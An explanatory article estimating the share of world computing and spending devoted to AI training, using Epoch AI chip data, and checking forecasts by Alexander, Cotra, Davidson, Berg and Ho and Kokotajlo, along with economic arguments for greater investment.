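# How much of the world's computing capacity should go to training AI models?

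## What counts as the world's computing capacity, and how much trains AI today

Developers create artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, through a long calculation called training. They give a program enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems, and computers adjust billions of numbers inside the program until its answers improve. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips in the same kinds of data centres, and chips are scarce enough that using them for one usually means less time for the other. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on this hardware, and a handful of developers use a large and growing share of it.

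Whether the share of computing used to train AI is too large or too small depends on how valuable and how risky better models are. Judging this requires an estimate of the current share, which varies by a factor of tens of thousands depending on how it is calculated. The numerator can be a single final training run (the run that produces a released model), all the computing that developers use for research and training, or everything they use, including inference. The denominator can be the capacity of every computer in the world, the capacity of AI chips alone, or gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year).

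### The units

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. The two units are easy to confuse because older writing often uses "FLOPS" to mean FLOP per second.

A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores each number. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a figure for the world's FLOP/s is hard to interpret unless it specifies the number format.

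Chips also differ by maker and model. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows the growth of AI, accounts for this in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Google's TPUv7 comes out at roughly 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

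These figures are the chips' rated speeds, but memory and software also affect what a chip delivers. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and rougher for inference.

### How many AI chips there are

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of them. Most sellers don't publish unit sales, so Epoch AI has to estimate them. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, partly based on what executives tell investors, and divides by an estimated price per chip (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

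One good outside check on this comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The revenue model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is a decent match, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% low, and this error matters more because a typical Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half H100s.

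Other chipmakers disclose less, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two big corrections from early 2026. Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's own disclosures into account, and raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36% after feedback from experts. A Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of an H100, so the Amazon correction came to only about 4% of the world total. The database also starts only in 2022, omits some smaller makers and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. These errors and gaps matter little compared with the growth of the total stock, which tripled in 2025 alone.

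The delay between selling a chip and running it matters more. A chip has to reach a data centre, go into a server and get electricity. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if that takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year, which supports the higher figure. But Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, which would lengthen the delay. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference case.

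The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, and its *AI chips* page reported that month that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what all makers had sold by the end of 2025. But the best estimates of who uses the chips are for December 2025, so a comparison should use that date.

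### Who uses them

Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the hardware they use. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta get only part of their companies' huge stocks of chips, because Google rents out a lot of capacity and both companies need chips for the systems that choose which adverts and posts people see.

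Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use by five frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. The last column below divides each median by 16 million.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
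| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Sum of medians | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The researchers get the ranges by feeding many uncertain inputs into a simulation and reporting the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that some of the inputs involve guesswork. Some of the five estimates are more reliable than others.

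The estimate for OpenAI is the best of them. The company disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. The researchers converted this power into a number of chips using the power draw of each type of server, assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. They also made a second estimate by dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. The power method gives 1.74 million chips and the spending method gives 1.64 million, a surprisingly small difference.

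The estimate for Anthropic is shakier. It rests mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips might explain the gap. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are uncertain because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their fleets, so the DeepMind range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

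The table's OpenAI estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. The Anthropic estimate already includes the comparable chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for them.

### From use to training

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million operating. The share would be 51% if only 12 million were operating, and it is 31% of everything sold. Adding the low ends of the five ranges gives 4.3 million (27% of the 16 million), and adding the high ends gives 8.8 million (55%). The total would be that low or that high only if all five estimates were badly wrong in the same direction.

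Much of that computing serves customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training and half for inference in 2025. If the split was the same at all five companies, research and training used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the operating stock.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. One half is probably too low for Anthropic, which spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, and it is a guess for the other three developers. The share would be 13% if the true average were one third and 26% if it were two thirds.

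The one-fifth figure also leaves out training by anyone other than the five developers. Epoch AI suggests that the chips outside the five developers go to smaller language-model companies, to inference on models that anyone can download, and to systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. Some of those chips are used for training. All five developers are American, but about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China, where several developers train their own large models. A worldwide figure for research and training would be higher than one fifth, but it is hard to tell how much higher.

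Final training runs, which produce the released models, use much less. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. If the pattern held for all five laboratories in 2025, their final training runs used less than a tenth of the world's operating AI chips.

### One run against the whole stock

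The largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and listed in the table as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations. Suppose every AI chip operating at the end of 2025 had worked only on that run.

Sixteen million H100-equivalents have a combined peak of about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Real training falls well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume 30% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed:

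5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30) ≈ 53,000 seconds

The job would take just under 15 hours, or 29 hours in 16-bit arithmetic, which the chips run at half the speed. With 12 million chips, those times become 20 and 39 hours. The job would therefore take roughly a day.

Nobody could do this in practice, because the chips are scattered among rival owners. Over a more realistic 90 days, the same run would occupy about 110,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits or 220,000 at 16 bits, around 1% of the stock. If each of the five developers had one such run going at all times, the five runs would occupy between 3% and 7% of the world's operating AI chips. This fits the evidence that experiments use more computing than final runs do.

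Developers may well have done bigger training runs since Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It has little data after early 2025 on models whose developers keep the details private. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would have taken the whole end-2025 stock three to six days.

### All computers, and all output

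The world's computing capacity includes phones, laptops, games consoles and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and adding up the capacity of these other devices is much harder than counting Nvidia's sales. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, used a total of 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and assumed by default that it would grow 25% a year.

Nine years of growth at 25% a year gives at most 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, about a third of what AI chips alone could do at 8 bits by the end of 2025. Since the total can't be smaller than one of its parts, either the world's hardware grew much faster than 25% a year or the two figures refer to different number formats (Grace doesn't name one), and quite possibly both. Grace also tried a rate of 86% a year, though she did not think it could plausibly persist. That rate gives a total of between 5 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s,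 with AI chips making up 8% to 60% of it. The old estimate shows little more than that AI chips are now a substantial part of the world's computing capacity and might be most of it.

Spending on AI is easier to compare with world output. Epoch AI expected capital expenditure on AI (spending on chips, data centres and other long-lived assets) to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. That is the cost of building capacity for every purpose. The cost of the part that developers use can be estimated by assuming they rent all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024. At that price, the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents would cost about $105 billion a year, or 0.1% of gross world product. Assuming 8-bit precision and 30% utilisation, the Grok 4 run needs about 234 million chip-hours and would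 cost around $460 million, or twice that at 16 bits. Spending is rising quickly. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The table below gives all nine fractions for the end of 2025, at 8 bits and 30% utilisation. It compares the single run with a full year of the stock's operations or a full year of output. The ranges in the middle column run from the lowest share consistent with Grace's figures to the case where AI chips make up nearly all of the world's capacity.

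| | Operating AI chips | All computers | Gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.17% | 0.01–0.17% | under 0.001% |
| Research and training at five developers (assumed half of use) | 19% | 1.5–19% | 0.05% |
| Everything the five developers use | 38% | 3–38% | 0.1% |

Someone deciding whether a chip should train a model or serve customers needs the first column, since a phone can't do either job for a frontier model. The last column is a better starting point for working out what people give up when money and electricity go into AI. The middle column has the worst data and the least practical use, but Grace needed it because she was asking what an AI could do if it took over every machine on Earth.

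## Thought experiments that measure a model against all the world's computers

Several writers have asked how much of the world's computing capacity it would take to train a single enormous model, and whether anyone could pay for it. Their answers range from a fraction of a percent to many times the capacity that exists. Most of them were trying to forecast when powerful AI would arrive or how big a project could get, not to say how much training is worth doing. But a claim that a future model would need a third of the world's computers can easily sound like a reason for or against building it, so it's worth checking where such figures come from.

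### Scott Alexander's ladder

In February 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the news that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted $7 trillion to expand the supply of chips. Alexander tried to work out what could require so much money. His numbers are very rough, as he said, but the steps are simple enough to check.

GPT-2 cost about $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million. GPT-5 would cost $2.5 billion, according to an estimate that Alexander considered extremely unreliable. By these figures, each generation costs 25 to 100 times as much as the last, and Alexander assumed a factor of 30. At that rate, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 about $2 trillion.

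He used the same factor of 30 for computing. He took the capacity of all the world's computers to be 10²¹ FLOP/s and GPT-4's training compute to be 10²⁵ FLOP:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²¹ = 10,000 seconds

So all the world's computers could have trained GPT-4 in a little under three hours (Alexander wrote two). OpenAI took about six months, roughly 2,000 times as long, which suggests it was using about 1/2000 of the world's computers. If each new model needs 30 times as much computing power as the last, GPT-5 would need about 1/70 of the world's computers, GPT-6 about 1/2, and GPT-7 about 15 times as many as there are.

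This estimate assumes that chips run at their full rated speed. At a more realistic 30% of that speed, GPT-4's training took up about 1/500 of the total. The estimate also assumes that computing rises in proportion to cost, but by Alexander's own figures, cost rose 25-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 while training compute rose 100-fold, presumably because a dollar bought more operations. Correcting either assumption would raise the shares.

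Growth in the world's computing capacity lowers the share that each future model would need. Alexander cited an estimate that capacity doubles every year and a half, which is tenfold in five years. He wrote that if a new generation came every five years, GPT-6 would need only a tenth of the world's computers and GPT-7 a third.

Those fractions don't follow from his assumptions. If demand rises 30-fold and supply tenfold, the share triples with each generation. If it starts at 1/2000 for GPT-4, it reaches only 1/74 for GPT-7. If it starts at 1/70 for GPT-5, it reaches about 1/7. Alexander's figures are right only if capacity has grown fivefold by GPT-6 and fiftyfold by GPT-7. At his doubling time, that means waiting three and a half years for GPT-6 and another five for GPT-7.

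| Share of the world's computers | GPT-5 | GPT-6 | GPT-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, fixed capacity | 1/70 | 1/2 | 15 times |
| Alexander, growing capacity | not given | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| Recomputed, growth from GPT-4 onwards | 1/670 | 1/220 | 1/74 |
| Recomputed, growth from GPT-5 onwards | 1/70 | 1/20 | 1/7 |
| Alexander's summary | 1% | 10% | all |

Just before his summary, he added algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from fewer operations. He estimated this at another factor of ten every five years and said he was revising his estimates down a little. But in the summary, his figure for GPT-7 rose from a third of the world's computers to all of them. The reduction should have been large, because a tenfold gain from algorithms on top of a tenfold gain from hardware would more than cancel a 30-fold step, so each generation would need a smaller share than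 the last.

Alexander's summary makes more sense if the gap between models is shorter than five years. The share rises tenfold per generation if capacity triples in between, which takes about two and a half years at his doubling time. That gap is also more plausible, since GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023.

### Who pays for the next model

Alexander thought that even if the world had enough chips for a training run, a company would still have to be able and willing to pay for it. OpenAI couldn't afford $75 billion. Microsoft or Google could, but he guessed that it might take half of the company's resources. Their willingness would depend on GPT-5. Nobody would want to build GPT-6 if GPT-5 was only a small improvement, but $75 billion would look like a bargain if GPT-5 came close to human ability and transformed whole industries.

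He compared this to an epidemic. When each patient infects more than one other person the disease spreads, and when each infects fewer than one it dies out. In the same way, each generation of AI has to bring about the next one by attracting more investment, by making the next model cheaper to build, or both. Alexander didn't write this as a formula, but it's easy to do. Suppose the next model would cost 30 times as much as the current one, the current model's help cuts that cost by a fraction *s*, and its success multiplies what investors will spend by *w*. Developers can then build the next model if

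*w* ≥ 30 × (1 − *s*)

Alexander thought an AI might make big projects 10% cheaper, but investors would still have to spend 27 times as much as before. Until AI becomes very good at designing chips and building power stations, nearly all of the increase has to come from investors.

If they lost interest, progress would slow but not stop. Factories would keep making chips, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a patient developer could spend ten years training GPT-7. Alexander expected human-level AI around the middle of the century in that case. If they stayed interested, he thought money could buy chips and electricity, but a shortage of training data might need a scientific breakthrough.

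Much of this soon went out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Alexander had allowed for this by saying that his version numbers meant steps in scale, whatever companies called their models. Grok 4 is the closest model in scale to his GPT-5, and its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 50 times the figure he used for GPT-4. By his method, with six months of training at full rated speed, Grok 4 would have needed between 1/1000 and 1/500 of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, whereas he had expected 1/70.

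The main reason is that his figure for the world's capacity was far too low for 2025. His starting figure and doubling time give about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for all the world's computers combined, but AI chips alone could do 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of that year.

Investors have been very willing to pay. In 2026, $1 trillion a year was heading into AI, more than 13 times the $75 billion Alexander estimated GPT-6 would cost. But there is no public sign that anyone has spent $75 billion on a single training run, and Grok 4's cost less than $1 billion. The industry as a whole met Alexander's condition, but it spread the money across serving customers, running experiments and training many different models instead of building the giant ones he had in mind.

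### Ceilings set by national and world output

Alexander's ladder has no upper limit, but forecasters estimating when a given amount of training would become affordable had to decide the most anyone would ever spend, usually as a share of economic output.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's spending assumptions. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that it would grow with the economy, at 3% a year. One percent of American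 GDP is now about $300 billion, and at Cotra's pace the largest run would reach that in the 2040s.

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected much less. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong prediction record) thought the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. The median forecasts for later years imply that this cost would double every 8.4 years and reach only about $300 million in 2050, a level the industry had passed by 2025. By 2022, Cotra had grown more doubtful that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025, but her original figure was within about a factor of two of Grok 4's cost.

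With her own inputs, Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithms, it gave about 20%. Hadshar found that the growth of spending was the largest cause of the difference.

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, split spending on the largest run into two parts:

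spending on the largest run = spending on computing worldwide × fraction of that computing used in the run

The split matters because the fraction can grow much faster than the supply of chips. Davidson guessed from the growth of chipmakers and wartime munitions factories that the world could expand its chip supply by about 22% a year with maximum effort. The fraction going into one run might grow tenfold in two or three years (his estimates differ between passages). For example, one buyer could take most of a year's output from Nvidia or its manufacturer TSMC and train a model with 100 times as much computing as any before it. Once the fraction reaches its limit, growth in the computing used for one run has to slow down again.

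In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson put the realistic limit at about 10% of everything the world's computers can do in a year. That could mean using 30% of them for four months, which he already found somewhat aggressive. At his request, Drew Lohn of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated the total at between 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for separate graphics chips and 2 × 10²⁹ with phones and other ordinary processors included. Davidson warned that these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimates are equivalent to 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so Alexander's 10²¹ was towards the low end.

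The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run could have been 1,000 to 10,000 times larger before reaching the 10% limit. Davidson expected this margin to shrink to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow faster than the world's computing capacity. Grok 4's share of AI chip capacity alone was 0.17%, so by that measure the margin had already shrunk to about 60-fold by the end of 2025.

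Davidson set a looser spending limit than Cotra. About 60% of GDP now goes to wages, and he reasoned that if AI did much of that work, the world might spend 10% of its output on computing. If a tenth of that went into the largest run, the run would cost 1% of gross world product, or roughly $1 trillion, compared with 0.25% under Cotra's cap. (A footnote in the report gives 3%, which seems to be left over from a draft that assumed 30% of output went to computing.) Davidson thought this sum believable because AI would by then be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year. This is a sensible forecast, but because it assumes that AI has already paid off, it can't help anyone decide whether to spend the money before then.

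Alexander reviewed both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing, but they greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected efficiency to rise about 30% each year, and it actually tripled each year. At that rate, algorithms become 30 times more efficient in about three years with no extra chips, so a calculation that counts only hardware will overestimate how much of the world's computing a given level of ability requires.

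### A project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo

Past government spending offers another way to set a ceiling. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, imagined the United States government pooling the country's private AI computing and spending as large a share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now. NASA's budget at the peak of Apollo was 0.8%, or $244 billion.

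They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% of the money going on hardware. An H100 gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, and they assumed that this improves by 30% a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

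Berg and Ho multiply correctly but wrongly describe the result as about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which they put at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's.

They also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and estimated that the project would have 27 million H100-equivalents and could do a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But 27 million H100s working for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% utilisation would do only about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the headline figure looks reasonable and 3 × 10²⁹ looks too high. Either way, an Apollo-sized programme could pay for a run several hundred times larger than any that had happened by mid-2025.

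This would take little extra money. On the trend that Berg and Ho projected, American companies would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, almost as much as the Apollo-sized budget. The government would mostly be pooling chips that companies already owned. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing and bring the next scale of training forward by about a year. The main sacrifice would be whatever work those chips had been doing before. Worldwide capital expenditure on AI has since grown to about four times the Apollo-sized budget in 2026.

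They said they weren't recommending or predicting a national project, and they listed reasons why one might fall short. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a surge in demand could raise their price, and developers need time for smaller test runs before they risk a huge one.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* starts from electricity instead of money. It describes a hypothetical training run that uses 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites. That is enough power for about 51,000 of Nvidia's large server racks, with a combined peak of nearly 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the Grok 4 run. The racks would cost about $150 billion and the buildings $90 billion, for a total of about $240 billion, almost exactly one year of the Apollo-sized budget.

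According to Epoch AI, this cluster would have roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips deployed when the piece came out in late 2025. However, the cluster's speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, while the estimate for the world's chips, about 10²² FLOP/s, appears to be for 16-bit. In the same format, the cluster comes to about 80% of the total, so the claim is still roughly right. Epoch AI's later count of chips lowers the figure to just under 60% of those operating at the end of 2025. The stock of chips is growing so fast that such comparisons go out of date within months.

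Alexander's earlier calculation for GPT-6 also gave ten gigawatts. He assumed, in effect, that future chips would use as much electricity per operation as the ones that trained GPT-4. The cluster Epoch AI describes would do about ten times as many operations per day with the same power.

### A trillion times more computing

The most extreme of these exercises is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, imagined that a fairy had visited Earth in 2016 and made every computer a trillion times faster. Projects that in reality used 10²³ FLOP could have used 10³⁵. He asked what researchers would have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had at the time.

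He sketched five projects:

- a game-playing system as large as a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and then on the whole internet
- an enormous language model, with copies organised into bureaucracies that researchers would breed for performance
- a virtual planet on which intelligence could evolve
- engineering simulations that automatically test and improve thousands of designs
- a simulated brain, adjusted over 100,000 generations until it did something intelligent

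Kokotajlo put the chance that something in this world would be transformative at 90%, while Cotra's forecast implied about 50%. Kokotajlo wanted to isolate that disagreement because it shifts the expected arrival of transformative AI by years. Someone who says 80% instead of 50%, but otherwise accepts Cotra's model, should expect it around 2040 instead of 2050.

The table below shows how long each run would take on all 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation.

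| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on all AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on Alexander's figure | 10²⁵ | 18 minutes |
| Alexander's GPT-5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 hours |
| Alexander's GPT-6 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 11 days |
| Davidson's limit for 2022 | 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 to 24 days |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 months |
| Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project | 1.2 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 5 to 12 months |
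| Alexander's GPT-7 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 11 months |
| One of Kokotajlo's projects | 10³⁵ | about 330,000 years |

These calculations are useful for judging scale, because they separate what nobody could do from what a rich company or a government could do if it wanted to. Kokotajlo's projects are out of reach at any price with existing hardware, which is why his thought experiment relies on a fairy. The Apollo-sized project and the 10-gigawatt run are both within reach.

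It doesn't follow that anyone should do them. Forecasters usually imagine some AI technology and ask how much computing it would need. A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post on the discussion site LessWrong pointed out that this assumes the technology would be a reasonable use of those resources, when there might be an easier way to get the same result or something better to build with the same resources. Kokotajlo instead fixed the amount of computing and asked what people could do with it, which the reviewer considered the post's main contribution.

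The reviewer was much less impressed by the five projects, because they "describe inputs, not outcomes". Kokotajlo had explained how his engineering simulations would use a trillion times more computing, but not what anyone would get from them. The reviewer also asked why researchers hadn't already tried a small version of the language-model bureaucracies, which they could have done with GPT-3's training budget. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results, but said he had left the arguments out partly to save space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. He added that he would be happy to read an explanation of why none of the five would work.

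The reviewer has the stronger argument about how to use resources. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of the Apollo-sized project could instead go to 400 runs the size of Grok 4's, a very large number of experiments, or answering customers' requests. The fact that the United States once spent 0.8% of its GDP on going to the Moon doesn't help in choosing among these uses.

Alexander's condition comes closer, because it at least requires each model to produce something people will pay for. But investors care about their own returns, and a model can be profitable while harming other people, or do a lot of good its developer can't charge for. To justify a share of the world's computing, one would have to estimate what the last chip added to training is worth to everyone and compare that with what the chip would be worth in its best other use.

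## The view that far more would be justified

People who think the world should put far more into AI usually start from the total earnings of the world's workers, something like $50 trillion a year. If AI could one day do most of their work, getting it even a few years sooner would be worth trillions of dollars, and today's spending on chips and training would be small by comparison.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put world labour income at about $50 trillion, while a 2024 Epoch AI report on how large training runs could get by 2030 put it at about $60 trillion. The difference hardly affects Epoch AI's argument that if developers could build AI that replaces human labour, it would make sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that income, before counting any extra growth.

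### What an earlier arrival would be worth

In an appendix to the 2024 report, Epoch AI's researchers estimated how much people should be willing to give up to bring full automation forward by ten years. They imagined a person who consumes the same amount, *c*, every year until year *T*, when AI automates nearly everything and consumption becomes unlimited. Each year before automation counts as a loss of *c*^(−γ), where γ sets how quickly extra consumption stops mattering. Each year afterwards counts as no loss at all. Losses shrink by a factor β for every year they lie in the future, so the total is

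*c*^(−γ) × (1 − β^(*T* + 1)) ÷ (1 − β)

The researchers set γ to 1 and discounted the future by 2% a year, which makes β 0.98. They then compared automation in 30 years at present consumption with automation in 20 years at lower consumption. The two are equally good if

lower consumption ÷ present consumption = (1 − 0.98²¹) ÷ (1 − 0.98³¹) ≈ 0.74

On these assumptions, people should be willing to give up 26% of their consumption every year until automation arrives. Americans consume about $18.75 trillion a year, so they would give up about $4.8 trillion of it (the report gives $4.7 trillion).

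Assuming unlimited consumption affects the answer surprisingly little, because with γ at 1, the first doubling of consumption gives people half of all the possible benefit. If automation raised consumption only tenfold, they should still give up 24%, and if it only doubled consumption, they should give up 15%. The discount rate matters more, with a rate of 5% a year lowering the original 26% to 17%.

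The bigger problem is that this is the most people should pay for a ten-year speed-up, and nothing in the calculation shows that the money would buy one. A simpler version makes it easier to see what the money has to achieve. Suppose that extra spending today has a probability *p* of bringing automation forward by one year, that the extra year is worth $50 trillion, and that it comes *T* years from now. At a discount rate *r*:

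present value = *p* × $50 trillion ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*

The table gives the present value of a 10% chance of gaining one year.

| Discount rate | Automation in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.1 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 5% | $3.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

The middle figure is about twice the world's capital expenditure on AI in 2026. On the same assumptions, an extra $1 trillion of spending pays for itself if it brings automation forward by 19 days on average. The Grok 4 training run, which cost about $460 million, would pay for itself if it brought automation forward by 13 minutes.

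These numbers explain why the argument persuades people, but the $50 trillion is what workers earn now, so it measures what the owners of AI might collect rather than what the world would gain. If AI replaced workers without raising output, the owners would gain what the workers lost, and the world as a whole would gain only the workers' free time. The world would gain more if AI also raised output, and $50 trillion a year could then be much too low.

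The company that pays for the research also gets only part of the benefit. Rivals copy good ideas, researchers change jobs, and customers often pay much less than a product is worth to them. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers, which are the standard reason for thinking private companies do too little research. For a developer that captured a twentieth of the value, spending $1 trillion would be worthwhile only if it brought automation forward by just over a year, although 19 days would be enough to make it worthwhile for society.

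### Carl Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, comes at the value of AI labour from the other end and starts with a single machine. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he estimates that an H100 chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, may do about as much computation as a human brain. Suppose that software used the chip as well as a skilled professional uses a brain. The chip could work all 8,760 hours of the year, and millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour:

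8,760 × $100 = $876,000 a year

A chip costing $30,000 would earn back its price in less than two weeks.

Not every chip could earn that much. At this wage, the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 would bring in $17.5 trillion a year, about a third of the world's labour income. Adding that much skilled labour would drive the wage down. The calculation also assumes software that can do a professional's whole job.

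An obvious objection is that computers have improved enormously for decades without speeding up economic growth. Shulman replies that computers could do only a few kinds of task, so there were soon few good uses for more computing. Historically, he says, doubling the amount of computing raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%. As AI takes on more kinds of work, he expects revenue to grow at least as fast as computing. The amount of computing was also small until recently. Ten million new H100s would add the equivalent of ten million brains to a world that already has eight billion, an increase of about 0.1%.

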